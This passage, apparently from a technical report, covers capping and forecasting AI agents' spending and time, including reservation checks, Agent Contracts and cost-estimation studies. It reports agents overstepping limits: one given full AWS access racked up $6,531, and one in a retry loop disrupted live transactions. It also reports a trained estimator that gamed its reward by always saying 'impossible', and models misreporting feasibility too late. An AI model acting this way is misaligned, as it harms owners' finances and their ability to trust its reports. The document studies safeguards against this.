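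Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, ask how closely a method can hold the overrun count to its target without making its bounds less accurate when tasks are stable. They prove that if the allowed margin around the target grows like √*T*, where *T* is the number of tasks, it need not slow the rate at which the bounds become accurate. A margin that grows more slowly makes the bounds less accurate. The count's chance variation also grows like √*T*. In 1,000 independent tasks with a 10% chance of overrun each, its standard deviation is about 9.5, and a √*T* margin might allow 69 to 131 overruns.

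Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step has a margin that doesn't grow, so its setting moves after every task, and the shop's bound would keep jumping between $14 and $31 even if its bugs never changed. Gui, Barber and Ma instead use the ordinary conformal bound and override it only when the count is about to leave the margin. Their method suits the shop better unless the shop, like the factory, has a fixed supply of something that each overrun uses up.

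### Bounds that the agent revises during a run

An agent that states a new bound every few steps gives the owner several bounds on the same task. Suppose it states five, each calibrated separately to hold on 90% of runs. At least one will fail on between 10% of runs, if they all fail on the same runs, and 50%, if no two fail on the same run.

This matters because the owner acts on the bounds as they arrive. Say she decides to let a run continue as soon as the agent's bound falls below $10. Some bounds are that low by mistake, and she will act on those too, so the bounds she acts on can fail more than 10% of the time. An agent could also raise its bound from $14 to $20 when it has spent $13, and to $35 when it has spent $19. Its last bound might always hold, but an owner who reserved $14 would still run out of money.

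She therefore needs a guarantee that covers every bound stated during the run. *COINS* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) limits the chance that any of a series of predictions about the same case is wrong. The simple way is to split the allowed failure rate among the bounds, as with separate limits on money and time. With five bounds, each may fail on only 2% of runs, which requires at least 49 past runs and makes the bounds high.

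COINS wastes less of the failure rate than splitting it between stages does. Suppose the agent states one bound at the start of a run and another halfway through, and the shop has 19 past runs plus the new one. A 10% failure rate lets the method exclude two of these 20 runs. Splitting the rate would exclude one run at each stage, the one whose cost was highest compared with the forecast at that stage. This is often the same run both times, which wastes an exclusion. COINS skips runs it has already excluded, so the second exclusion goes to a different run and the second bound can be lower. The new run is equally likely to be any of the 20, so its chance of being excluded is 10%.

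The guarantee holds at whatever stage the owner decides to act. It also means that revised bounds can only fall, since a cost once ruled out stays ruled out. Li and colleagues applied COINS to problems such as diagnosing skin diseases, where each stage adds new test results, but not to agents.

Bounds on spending at single steps don't bound spending over a whole run, so Besanson derives a limit on total overspending that holds, with a stated probability, at every point in the run at once. His software still uses the normal formula, which covered too few replies in his test. It doesn't yet use this limit or the conformal bounds on single steps.

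Revising a bound between tasks carries a similar risk. If the owner recalculates her 90% bound after every bug and quotes it to a customer on the day it is lowest, she is choosing the day her record was luckiest. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, point out that the ordinary guarantee requires fixing the number of past runs in advance. Their version holds at any moment she picks, even after looking at the data. It uses a higher-ranked past cost to achieve this, so her bound will be higher.

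## When can a spending or time limit be guaranteed by stopping?

A cap doesn't require records of past runs or a forecast, as a bound calculated from past runs does, because the harness stops the agent before it exceeds the limit, whatever the agent is doing. If the harness does this properly, the shop's owner will pay no more than $10 for work on the discount bug, whether or not the agent fixes it.

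Prediction can't give the same guarantee for every task. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish, a result known as the halting problem. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is "it finishes" and finishes if the answer is "it runs forever", so either answer would be wrong. There is also no procedure that can take any program and give a time by which it will finish if it ever does. With such a procedure, one could run the program for that long and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never finish.

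This matters for agents because they write and run programs, and the shop's agent might write a test that loops forever. The running time of many programs is easy to bound, such as one that prints 50 product names, and a harness can stop any program after a fixed time. But if the harness stops an agent at its 50th step, there is no general way to tell whether the agent would have fixed the bug at the 51st or never.

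### A worst case from the turn limit

The simplest cap is a limit on turns, where each turn is one call to the model. Suppose the harness allows 50 turns and limits each reply to 8,000 tokens, and the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once, is 200,000 tokens. At the Claude Opus 4.5 prices used earlier, a full prompt costs at most $1.25, which is the price of writing all of it to the cache at $6.25 per million tokens. A full reply costs $0.20, at $25 per million tokens. The 50 turns therefore cost at most $72.50.

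No run can spend more than this on the model's tokens, but the bound is very loose. With caching, a run of 50 turns that each add 2,000 tokens to the history, including 400 of output, would cost about $2.35, and the bound is 31 times that. If the agent finishes in 20 turns, the run costs about $0.64, and the bound is 113 times that.

It's hard to tighten the bound much. The prompt can't be full on the first turn, for example, but accounting for this makes little difference. If the harness trims tool results so that the history grows by at most 12,000 tokens per turn, the prompt first fills up on turn 17, and the maximum number of tokens read falls only from 10 million to 8.4 million. Assuming that the cache always works would lower the bound more, but a worst case can't rely on that because cached text expires, perhaps while the agent waits for a slow test.

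The $72.50 also leaves out tool fees, rented machines and sub-agents (agents that the first one starts to do part of the work). If every turn can start a sub-agent with 50 turns of its own, the run can make 2,550 calls and cost about $3,700.

Engineers who write real-time software, such as the program that controls a car's brakes, calculate similar bounds. In worst-case execution time analysis, they set a maximum number of repetitions for every loop, find the slowest path through the program, and add up the time each instruction could take on a particular processor. A loop that repeats at most 100 times and takes at most 2 microseconds per repetition can't take more than 200 microseconds. These bounds can be loose too, partly because the engineers also have to assume a cache miss wherever they can't rule one out. However, every path through the brake program ends with a finished calculation,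 so the engineers get a completion bound, whereas an agent's run can end at turn 50 with the tests still failing.

### Checking before each call

A harness can enforce a much lower limit if it checks the money before every call. It should allow the call only if

spent so far + most the next call can cost + reserve for a safe stop ≤ limit.

The reserve pays for ending the run cleanly, for example by undoing half-finished edits and writing a note for whoever takes over. Suppose the limit is $10, the next call can cost at most $0.90, and the reserve is $0.60. If the agent has spent $8.20, adding the call and the reserve gives $9.70, so the call can go ahead. If it has spent $9.10, the total is $10.60, so the agent must hand over instead.

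The $10 limit holds because no allowed call can take spending above $9.40, so when the harness refuses a call, at least the $0.60 reserve is left for the safe stop. This guarantee requires knowing the maximum cost of a single call but not how many calls the task will take, so it works for an agent that has no plan.

The harness can calculate a call's maximum cost quite closely because it has the prompt before sending it. At the prices above, a prompt of 112,000 tokens costs at most $0.70 and a reply of up to 8,000 tokens costs at most $0.20. The harness can also shorten the reply when little of the budget remains. If the agent has spent $8.60, the same prompt still fits the budget with a reply limit of 4,000 tokens, though a reply that gets cut off may be useless. The software for coordinating agents described in *Concordat* (2026) limits each reply to the tokens left in a token budget.

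*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) proves that reserving money before each call keeps spending within the limit under certain assumptions. The estimate of the prompt's length must never be too low, and the provider must not bill for more output than the harness allowed. The provider must also report its charges accurately and keep its prices fixed during the run.

The first assumption takes some care to satisfy. Khan estimates the number of tokens from the length of the text, but for complicated tool descriptions the true count was up to 1.88 times that estimate, so he doubles it for Anthropic's models. He also excludes reasoning models from the proof because, he says, providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. Whether the limit covers hidden reasoning depends on how each provider defines it, so the owner should check the definition for the model she uses.

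Khan compared this method with five others on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a $0.02 spending limit. The other five overspent in all 30 trials, and his never did. Three of the five were turn limits, which don't measure money. The other two tracked dollars but checked them after each call, so they allowed one call too many. In a similar test with a spending limit of about half a cent, spending under turn limits reached as much as 1,395% of the limit.

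Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's replies, so the 30 trials were nearly identical and count as little more than one observation per method. Better evidence comes from 160 runs with varying amounts of randomness, in which his method never overspent. A four-line counter that used the same estimates did equally well in a single-agent test. The important step is checking before the call with a high enough estimate, which takes very little software.

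High estimates leave money unused. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost of a call on average, with a median of 2.5. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a limit of $0.05, it allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, although the agent had spent only $0.0404. Asking the provider to count the tokens first lowers the reservation to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the actual cost but adds about one to two seconds per call.

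A time limit works in the same way. Suppose the agent has 120 minutes and has used 104. If the test suite takes at most 6 minutes and a safe stop takes at most 5, the agent can run the tests and still end by minute 115. Few steps come with a guaranteed maximum time, so the harness has to set one and cut off any step that exceeds it. Cutting off an expensive call may not keep the agent within a spending limit, because the provider may not refund what it has already charged.

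### Several calls at once

Agents often make several calls in parallel, which can break the rule. Suppose the shop's agent has spent $8.20 and starts three calls at once, each costing at most $0.90. If the harness checks each call separately against the $8.20, all three pass, because one call plus the safe stop, at up to $0.60, would bring spending to at most $9.70. Together, the three calls can bring spending to $10.90, and the safe stop can bring it to $11.50.

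The harness can prevent this by checking the balance and setting the money aside in one indivisible step. After the first call reserves $0.90, the check for the second starts from $9.10, so the second call has to wait. If the first call costs only $0.20, the harness releases the other $0.70. The sum for the second call is then $8.40 + $0.90 + $0.60 = $9.90, and it can go ahead.

Khan tested this with three parallel calls and a limit of $0.0006. The harness estimated that each call would cost at most $0.00031, and each cost $0.00023. When the harness checked the calls without reserving money, all three ran in each of 30 trials and spent a total of $0.00069 per trial. When it used a lock, which lets only one call at a time check the balance and reserve money, one call ran in each trial and no trial overspent.

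Dividing the limit among the calls beforehand also prevented overspending, but none of the calls could start because each one's share, $0.0002, was below the estimate. The undivided limit would have covered one call. With a limit of $0.001, all three ran. Khan's own software uses the programming language Rust to stop programmers from forgetting these precautions. A program that tries to spend the same budget twice doesn't compile.

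A reservation also keeps the cap valid when a call fails partway through. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that reserves the maximum use of a call before sending it. If the connection fails and the call's use can't be measured, the system charges the full reservation, which can overstate the cost. It releases the reservation only when it has confirmed that the call never started.

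When an agent passes part of its budget to a sub-agent, that amount must be deducted from the first agent's budget, or both can spend it. *Concordat* enforces this, but an early version of its software accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $10 could have handed over −$5 and been left with $15. That version also ignored an exhausted dollar budget. The next version fixed both faults.

### Costs that arrive late

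The rule also fails if the figure for "spent so far" is out of date. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a user who, in May 2026, gave an agent full access to an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, and asked it to scan a hobbyist network called DN42 by a deadline. The agent rented five large servers and other equipment, then repeatedly reran its setup instructions, which duplicated the equipment. The user noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

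A token cap would not have limited spending on the rented servers. An AWS budget would have reacted too late, because it relies on billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. If the shop's agent rents a machine at $3 an hour, the figure the harness checks could be missing up to $72 of rent.

The harness can avoid the delay by counting the full cost of an order when the agent places it. Before the agent rents the machine for two hours, the harness sets aside $6, and something outside the agent switches the machine off when the time is up. *InfoQ* recommends blocking expensive servers and sending alerts when an agent orders a machine. AWS records these orders within minutes.

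A runaway agent can also spend a lot before an alert reaches anyone. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), by Google's cybersecurity business Mandiant, is the source of a case that Pogorelec (2026) reported in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. According to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a financial company was using an agent to correct errors in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted record, and the tool it used to reformat such records failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, and disrupted live transactions.

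Those calls cost about $3.30 each, and together more than $800 a minute. If someone had received an alert and stopped the agent after ten minutes, the company would still have lost over $8,000. If the harness had checked a $100 limit before each call, it would have stopped the agent after about 30 calls.

Many products called budgets or limits only send alerts, and those that do stop the agent differ in how much it can still overspend.

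| Control | What it checks | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | Number of calls | Any amount of spending per call, up to the worst case |
| Dollar limit checked after each call | Cost of finished calls | One call, or several in parallel |
| Anthropic's session budget | Cost of the session so far | The rest of the last request |
| AWS Budgets | Billing data up to 24 hours old | Up to a day's spending |
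| Reservation before each call | Cost so far plus the maximum for calls under way and the next one | Nothing, if the estimates and prices are right |

Khan recommends the AWS tool for agents that use a single AWS account, because it can cut off access automatically and the agent's own code can't bypass it. But *InfoQ*'s account of the delay suggests that it can act hours too late. A control like this works well as a backup to a harness that checks each call.

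Even a limit that a provider calls a cap may not hold. Morales reported that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap was billed $18,000. An attacker had run up the charges using an exposed key.

Khan also collected 63 reports of agents overspending in open-source projects between 2023 and April 2026. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days on Anthropic's coding agent. Retry loops were the most common cause in his wider collection of 110 reports and requests, although a second reader who sorted the same cases agreed only moderately with his categories. He found no case where anyone had prevented the overspending before a user paid. But he searched for complaints, and users rarely complain about a loss that a limit prevented, so his collection can't show how often limits work.

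### Actions that cannot be undone

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. *Agent libOS* notes that if the accounting fails after an action has affected the outside world, the effect remains. The harness therefore has to count an action's full cost, including later costs, before the agent takes it. A $5-a-month subscription with a one-year minimum uses $60 of the limit on the first day.

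Some actions also make it more expensive to stop. Suppose the agent wants to convert the shop's customer database to a new format. The call that starts the conversion costs at most $0.90, but finishing or reversing the conversion could then cost $3. The reserve must cover a safe stop after the action, so it rises from $0.60 to $3. If the agent has already spent $8.20, the total is $8.20 + $0.90 + $3 = $12.10, which is over the limit, so it must not start the conversion. At $5 spent, the total would have been $8.90, so it could have started then.

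The cap is therefore only as reliable as the list of what a safe stop requires. If the agent edits a separate copy of the code, the list is short, because the agent can leave the live shop as it is. If the agent edits the live shop directly, a safe stop may need several calls, and the harness can't calculate their maximum cost unless somebody has worked out in advance how to restore the shop. A saved backup and a tested restore script would make the cost of stopping small and predictable.

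### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) combines limits like these with a definition of success. It opens with a system of four research agents from late 2025. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification, and the bill had reached $47,000 by the time anyone noticed eleven days later. The system had no budget and no rule for when to stop.

Their contract has seven parts. For the discount bug, it might look like this.

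| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *I*, input | What the agent receives | The shop's code and a report of the bug |
| *O*, output | The form and minimum quality of the result | A code change that passes the existing tests |
| *S*, skills | What the agent may use | File search, editing and tests, but no payments |
| *R*, resources | A limit for each resource | $10 and 50 calls |
| *T*, time | The start and the longest duration | Two hours from 2 p.m. |
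| Φ, success criteria | Weighted conditions and a pass mark | Two discount codes give the right total |
| Ψ, termination conditions | Events that end the run | A limit reached, a cancellation or a fatal error |

A contract ends in one of four ways. It is fulfilled if the agent meets the success criteria within the limits, violated if the agent breaches a limit first, expired if the time runs out, and terminated if somebody cancels it. *R* sets the cap and Φ defines what counts as a fix, but nothing in the contract makes a fix more likely, so the owner still needs past runs to estimate how often the agent will fulfil the contract.

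When an agent gives work to sub-agents, their combined budgets must not exceed its own. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10% to 15% in reserve and dividing the rest equally, by the expected difficulty of each part, or by negotiation. With a $10 budget, the shop's agent could keep $1.50 in reserve and give three sub-agents $2.83 each. If one finishes for $1, the unused $1.83 goes into the reserve, bringing it to $3.33 for whichever sub-agent needs more.

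Ye and Tan's contracts don't fully guarantee their limits. They measure tokens after each call, so a call can exceed the budget before the harness stops the agent. They check the time before each action, so an action that begins one minute before the deadline can run past it. Ye and Tan suggest limiting the length of replies, which makes the cost limit approximate. Reserving the maximum a call could use before making it would prevent most of the overrun.

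### What the contract experiments found

Ye and Tan tested contracts in four experiments, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for changes. The contract limited the agents to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of changes, compared with six rounds and no token limit without it.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
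|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Standard deviation | about 73,000 | about 3,200 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract reduced average token use by 90% and made it far more predictable. The agents solved five fewer problems. This could be due to chance, but an experiment with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

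The 50,000-token cap probably caused little of this reduction, since the average run under a contract used only 7% of it. The contract also halved the maximum number of rounds and told the agents how much of their budget they had used. Either change could have reduced token use, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

In the second experiment, three agents researched, analysed and wrote reports on 50 topics. Ye and Tan report that no run violated the budget-sharing rule, under which the sub-agents' budgets can't add up to more than the total. One sub-agent still exceeded its own budget by 40%, using 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the harness stopped it. The reports' quality varied much less under contracts, but most of that difference came from one very bad report written without a contract.

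The third experiment gave a model 50 logic puzzles with different time limits and amounts of reasoning. With a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning, it solved 70% and ran out of time on 26%. With a 90-second limit and a medium amount of reasoning, it solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%. So the harness could guarantee that each attempt would end within 30 seconds, but a 30-second bound on the time needed to solve a puzzle would have held for only 70% of the puzzles.

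In the fourth experiment, agents wrote messages for 24 emergencies. Contracts reduced token use by 23% without a detectable loss of quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its work and never submitted anything, so a limit can sometimes help an agent finish.

### Having something ready at the deadline

A stopped agent is more useful if it can return a usable result. In *Composing Real-Time Systems* (1991), Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished two kinds of algorithm whose answers improve with more time. An interruptible algorithm can stop at any moment and return its best answer so far. A contract algorithm needs to know its time limit before it starts and may have no usable answer if it is stopped early.

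Suppose the owner wants a better description for each product in the shop. An interruptible agent would first write a rough description of every product, then improve them one by one. An agent that works to a contract could spend the first half of its time studying competitors and the second half writing. Its descriptions might be better if it runs to the end, but if the owner stops it halfway, she will have no new descriptions.

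Russell and Zilberstein showed how to turn any contract algorithm into an interruptible one by running it repeatedly and doubling the time allowed for each attempt. The agent could take 5 minutes, then 10, 20 and 40, keeping the result of the longest finished attempt. These attempts end after 5, 15, 35 and 75 minutes. If the owner stops the agent after 74 minutes, the 40-minute attempt is unfinished, so she gets the result of the 20-minute one after waiting 3.7 times as long as it took.

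With longer schedules, this ratio approaches four but never reaches it. If the first attempt takes one unit of time, the attempts take 1, 2, 4, ..., 2*ᵏ* units, which add up to 2*ᵏ*⁺¹ − 1. The worst moment to stop is just before the last attempt ends, when the longest finished attempt took 2*ᵏ*⁻¹ and the total is just under four times that. So once the first attempt is finished, an agent stopped at any moment has a result at least as good as a single attempt would have given in a quarter of the elapsed time.

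Doubling gives the lowest ratio among schedules that multiply the time by a fixed number. If each attempt takes *r* times as long as the last, the ratio approaches *r*²/(*r* − 1), which is 4 for *r* = 2 and 4.5 for *r* = 1.5 and *r* = 3. Zilberstein and colleagues later proved that no schedule on a single processor can guarantee a ratio below 4.

The guarantee assumes that a longer attempt never gives a worse result, which isn't always true of agents. Longer attempts often give no better result, as on most AgentTime tasks. An agent can also improve its last draft instead of starting again, which may save time but can carry over a mistake. If the owner knows the deadline from the start, she doesn't need the schedule, because the agent can plan a single attempt for the full time.

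An agent that always holds a usable draft can guarantee a deadline, because it only has to deliver the best version it has by then. The time to produce the first draft still needs its own bound, perhaps from past runs. After that, the agent should work on a copy and replace the draft only when the new version has passed its checks. It must also leave time to stop safely, so that the deadline doesn't fall in the middle of a replacement.

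For the discount bug, a usable draft could be a temporary rule that the checkout accepts only one code per order. The agent may be able to add and test this rule in ten minutes, then look for the real fault until Friday. If it doesn't find the fault, the sale can still start, and the checkout will charge the right total but refuse a second code. If the owner had already advertised that customers could combine two codes, the temporary rule would not be a usable draft, and a deadline could guarantee her nothing better than the original checkout.

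## Do agents spend well under a budget, and warn in time when it is too small?

A $10 cap protects the shop's owner from a $31 bill, but she may learn that $10 was too little only after the agent has spent it all. She would rather find out when it has spent $4, while she can still raise the limit, give the bug to a programmer or drop it. She also wants the agent to spend the $10 sensibly, without paying $6 for a data service when a free search would do.

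### Asking again at every step

In *BAGEN*, the study behind the scoring formula for ranges, Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can give such a warning. They first logged each step, its cost and the outcome while an agent worked through a task without a budget. They then replayed the log up to the first step, up to the second, and so on, and each time asked the same model how much more the task would need. The model had to answer with a range or with the word "impossible", which meant that the task could no longer succeed within a limit stated in the question.

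The agents didn't estimate during the original run because estimating also uses tokens, which would have been counted together with the tokens used for the task. At each replayed step, the model's input included only what had happened up to then.

The tasks came from four environments: the Sokoban puzzles, questions from Search-R1, coding tasks from SWE-bench and the simulated warehouse. Agents had 3,500 tokens to combine the results of several searches in Search-R1, and up to 160 turns for the coding tasks. Warehouse runs have no built-in pass or fail, so the team gave each run a cash target and limits on time, storage and spending, chosen so that half of the recorded runs met them. Each of the five models did 128 runs per environment, or 64 for coding. All five models now have successors.

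### Ranges that are mostly too low

The table gives the share of ranges that contained the true remaining cost, on runs that succeeded.

| Model | Coding | Search | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
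| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

A range can miss the true cost even when its upper end holds. If the agent says "$3 to $5 more" and needs only $2, an owner who set aside $5 has enough. But in all 20 pairs of model and environment, the true cost was above the range more often than below it. GPT-5.2's coding ranges missed 55.7% of the time, so the true cost probably exceeded their upper ends in 28% to 56% of estimates. For Opus, the same reasoning gives 35% to 70%.

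Bai's team also found underestimates before runs began. Rereading could partly explain those, but not the underestimates in *BAGEN*, whose token counts leave out history that the model rereads. Lin and colleagues suspect overconfidence, since the weaker models in an environment tended to be more optimistic.

The wording of the question may have made the ranges worse, because it called for a range "as tight as possible" that still covered the true cost, and named no confidence level. When Ouyang and colleagues asked agents partway through a run for the 5th and 95th percentiles of the remaining cost, the ranges contained the actual remaining cost 77.0% of the time. Their models and tasks were different too, but an owner who wants an upper bound should at least ask for a high percentile rather than a tight range.

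Agents that are better at a task aren't reliably better at estimating its cost. Opus solved the most coding tasks (71.9%), but GPT-5.2, which solved 57.8%, gave better estimated ranges. Across all 20 pairs, the correlation between success and estimate quality was about 0.35, which could easily be chance in a sample that small.

In the warehouse, the team also compared the agents with simple extrapolation, which multiplies the average cost per turn so far by the number of turns left. The agents mostly forecast storage better, but extrapolation was often just as good for spending. Extrapolation only works when the number of turns is known, so it can't replace a forecast for the discount bug.

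### Warnings that come too late

On runs that failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. That share fell sharply only in the last 20% of the run. If the shop's agent behaves like this, it will probably still rate a bug fixable at $6 when it won't fix it for $10, and most of its warnings will come after $8.

A harness can send a notice at $7.50, much like the one in the Limitation of Cost clause, without input from the agent. But the notice only shows how much has been spent. The owner also needs to know whether the remaining $2.50 is enough, and the agents misjudged that.

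Seeing more of the run didn't reliably help models tell feasible tasks from impossible ones. Lin and colleagues scored each model on its opening estimates alone, then on all its estimates. Including later estimates raised Gemini's score on Sokoban by 21.9 points but lowered Qwen's on coding by 12.5.

### Stopping at the first warning

Late warnings can still save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run as soon as the agent first said "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failing runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

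Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose the owner has 100 bugs and each fix is worth $40. The agent fixes 70, and each of the 30 failures uses its full $10 budget. Stopping early would save $84 to $192 of the $300 spent on failures, but it would also lose 1.6 to 4.2 fixes, worth $64 to $168. If the models that save the most also lose the most fixes, the owner gains very little.

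The results look much better for her when split by environment. Of the 562 false alarms, where a model said "impossible" during a run that went on to succeed, 545 came from the warehouse. GPT-5.2 raised 176 there, on more than a quarter of its estimates for reachable targets. On coding tasks, the five models raised no false alarms in 2,560 estimates. But they raised an alarm in only 44 of 125 failing runs, and the saving ranged from 7% of the tokens in those runs for Qwen to 51% for Gemini. The team sampled only some steps of each coding run, so a harness that asked at every step might catch more failures and also raise some false alarms. A coding agent's "impossible" is therefore worth taking seriously, but the lack of an alarm is little evidence that a run will succeed.

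These savings leave out the cost of questioning the model. Each question makes the model reread its history, so asking one at every step of a long run can cost as much as the work itself.

### Training a model to estimate

Before Lin and colleagues trained their small model on Sokoban, it correctly judged whether a puzzle could still be solved within the budget 25.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Training it on examples with the right answers raised this to about 90%. Its ranges for the remaining cost improved much less. They contained the true value 10.5% of the time at first, and 47% after the examples and a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

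Reinforcement learning without the examples taught the model to answer "impossible" every time. This is unsurprising, because the reward for a correct "impossible" was 0.2 and half of the test cases were impossible. A model that always gave that answer therefore averaged 0.1, nearly five times the untrained model's average. Anyone who rewards an agent for its warnings has to make sure that it can't score well by warning every time.

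The training also carried over poorly to other work, so an estimator trained on puzzles could not be relied on to give estimates for bug fixes. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on search questions, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on their own task. Training and testing in the warehouse environment worked well, and 78.5% of the spending ranges contained the true amount. But when the team trained the small model on coding runs, only about half of its answers had the right format, and it gave no usable ranges.

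### A forecaster outside the agent

A separate model can forecast the cost of a run instead of the agent. TokenCast, a trained predictor from Ouyang and colleagues, uses a set of decision-tree models to forecast the rest of a run's cost from its log.

It describes any stretch of a run with three numbers: the number of calls to the model (*n*), how much the prompt grows (*g*), and the cost of everything except rereading the stretch's opening prompt (*b*). If the opening prompt has *L* tokens, the stretch costs *nL* + *b*.

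In one recorded run, an agent using Qwen3.8-27B answered a question about a long document. Its first prompt had 129,714 tokens, and it reread that prompt in each of its six calls. This used 778,284 tokens, while everything else used 9,181. The agent had its answer after the first call but couldn't save it because a file with that name already existed. It used the other five calls, and 83% of the tokens, to replace the file and check the result. When the save failed, TokenCast raised its forecast of the total from 526,000 tokens to 835,000. The run used 787,465.

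TokenCast predicts the three numbers for the next stretch and for everything after it, then combines them using the rule that counts added text once for every later call. A separate model forecasts the remaining cost directly, and a final model, trained on the errors of both forecasts, corrects the result. The direct forecast is more accurate before a run, but the combined one is more accurate once calls have finished, because TokenCast can then measure how fast the prompt is growing.

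After each call it forecasts again, using clues such as the size of the last prompt, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls since the agent last made progress. The forecasts require no extra calls to a language model. On coding tasks, an average run had about 20 forecasts, which took 33 milliseconds in total, while a typical run lasted 129 seconds.

In another recorded run, TokenCast updated its forecast while GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in xarray, a Python library for data. The forecast started at 195,000 tokens. After the 14th call, a test crashed because of an outdated name in another library. The forecast rose to 282,000, and the upper end of its 90% range moved from 334,000 to 368,000. The agent worked around the crash, its checks passed, and the forecast fell to 252,000, close to the 243,000 the agent finally used. It used 92,000 of those tokens to review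 and submit its changes after the fix was working.

During runs on the coding tasks, the agents' own estimates of the remaining tokens had average errors only 2% to 13% smaller than those of a forecast that always gave the median of past runs. TokenCast's errors were 30% to 54% smaller than that forecast's. Across all four test sets and six models, TokenCast's errors during runs were on average 27.8% smaller than those of the best of the four other methods compared.

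### What the better forecasts save

Ouyang and colleagues tested the forecasts on 288 recorded GPT-5.4 coding runs. They set seven token budgets and compared a plain cap with a rule that stops a run once the tokens spent plus the tokens still forecast exceed the budget. They also tested the rule with the agent's own estimates in place of the forecasts. The table shows three of the budgets. Token counts are in thousands per run and include tokens spent on forecasting.

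| Budget | Runs that reached their end under a plain cap | Tokens with a plain cap | Tokens with TokenCast | Tokens when asking the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 30.2% | 154.7 | 101.1 | 162.0 |
| 277 | 59.7% | 210.4 | 165.0 | 272.1 |
| 604 | 89.9% | 280.7 | 258.8 | 492.9 |

With TokenCast, the same share of runs finished as under the plain cap, but token use was 21.3% lower on average over the seven budgets. The saving was largest, 34.6%, at the smallest budget, where most runs would have hit the cap anyway and stopping early avoided the most waste. Asking the agent for a forecast was worse than not forecasting at all. The questions used 166,000 tokens per run on average, and stopping runs based on the answers ended so many too soon that only 44% finished, compared with 60% under the plain cap.

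TokenCast predicts when a run will stop using tokens, but a run may stop because the agent has given up, without having fixed anything. GPT-5.4 solved only about four in ten of these tasks. When the agent answers "impossible", it is judging whether it can succeed, so the owner could use both. TokenCast would forecast the cost after every call, and the harness would ask the agent for its judgment only when that forecast nears the limit.

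TokenCast also needs records of similar work. On types of task that were new to it, its errors during a run were 1.47 times as large as those in the agent's own estimates. After it learned from 20 tasks of the new type, they were 0.85 times as large. When trained on one harness and tested on another, it was only 4% more accurate during a run than using the median of past runs as the estimate. A team that has just changed its harness or taken on a new kind of work might do better to ask the agent for estimates at first, then switch to TokenCast after recording a few dozen tasks.

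### Showing the agent what it has left

A forecast helps the owner decide when to stop a run, but it doesn't make the agent spend better. The simplest way to try to improve the agent's spending is to tell it how much budget it has left. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a fixed number of web searches and page visits, and stopped the run when either ran out. Their Budget Tracker adds a short note after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. At the start, it also gives the agent advice on how to search when the budget is large or small.

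Accuracy rose with the tracker in all nine comparisons, which covered three models on three sets of difficult research questions. The gains were usually only one to three percentage points, and some were no larger than the variation between repeats. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 12.6% to 14.6%.

Agents in these tests used too little of their budgets. With 100 searches and 100 page visits available, Gemini used about 14 searches and one visit per question before it answered or gave up. The tracker made it use more of its budget. With ten calls allowed per tool, the tracker raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, but it also raised the cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. A visible budget can thus improve results without lowering the bill. The team stresses a different comparison, in which the agent with the tracker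 and ten calls per tool did as well as the agent with 100 calls per tool and no tracker, which cost 9.9 cents per question.

The same team's larger system, BATS, keeps a tree of planned steps, checks each proposed answer against the question, and decides from the remaining budget whether to continue, change direction or start again. With 100 calls per tool, it raised Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. When the team let it stop at the first answer that passed its check, it scored 18.7%, so about half of the gain came from continuing until the budget ran out. For an agent built like this, a $10 limit becomes the usual cost of a task as well as the maximum, much as a requested time became a target in AgentTime.

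### Paying to find out more

Agents also have to decide whether the next piece of information is worth its price. Suppose the shop's agent thinks it has found the faulty line. A full test costs $0.50, and a wrong fix costs $3 to undo. If the agent is 70% sure, skipping the test has an expected cost of 0.3 × $3 = $0.90, so it should test. If it is 90% sure, the expected cost is $0.30, so it should skip the test. An agent that is 90% sure but right only 70% of the time will skip tests it should run.

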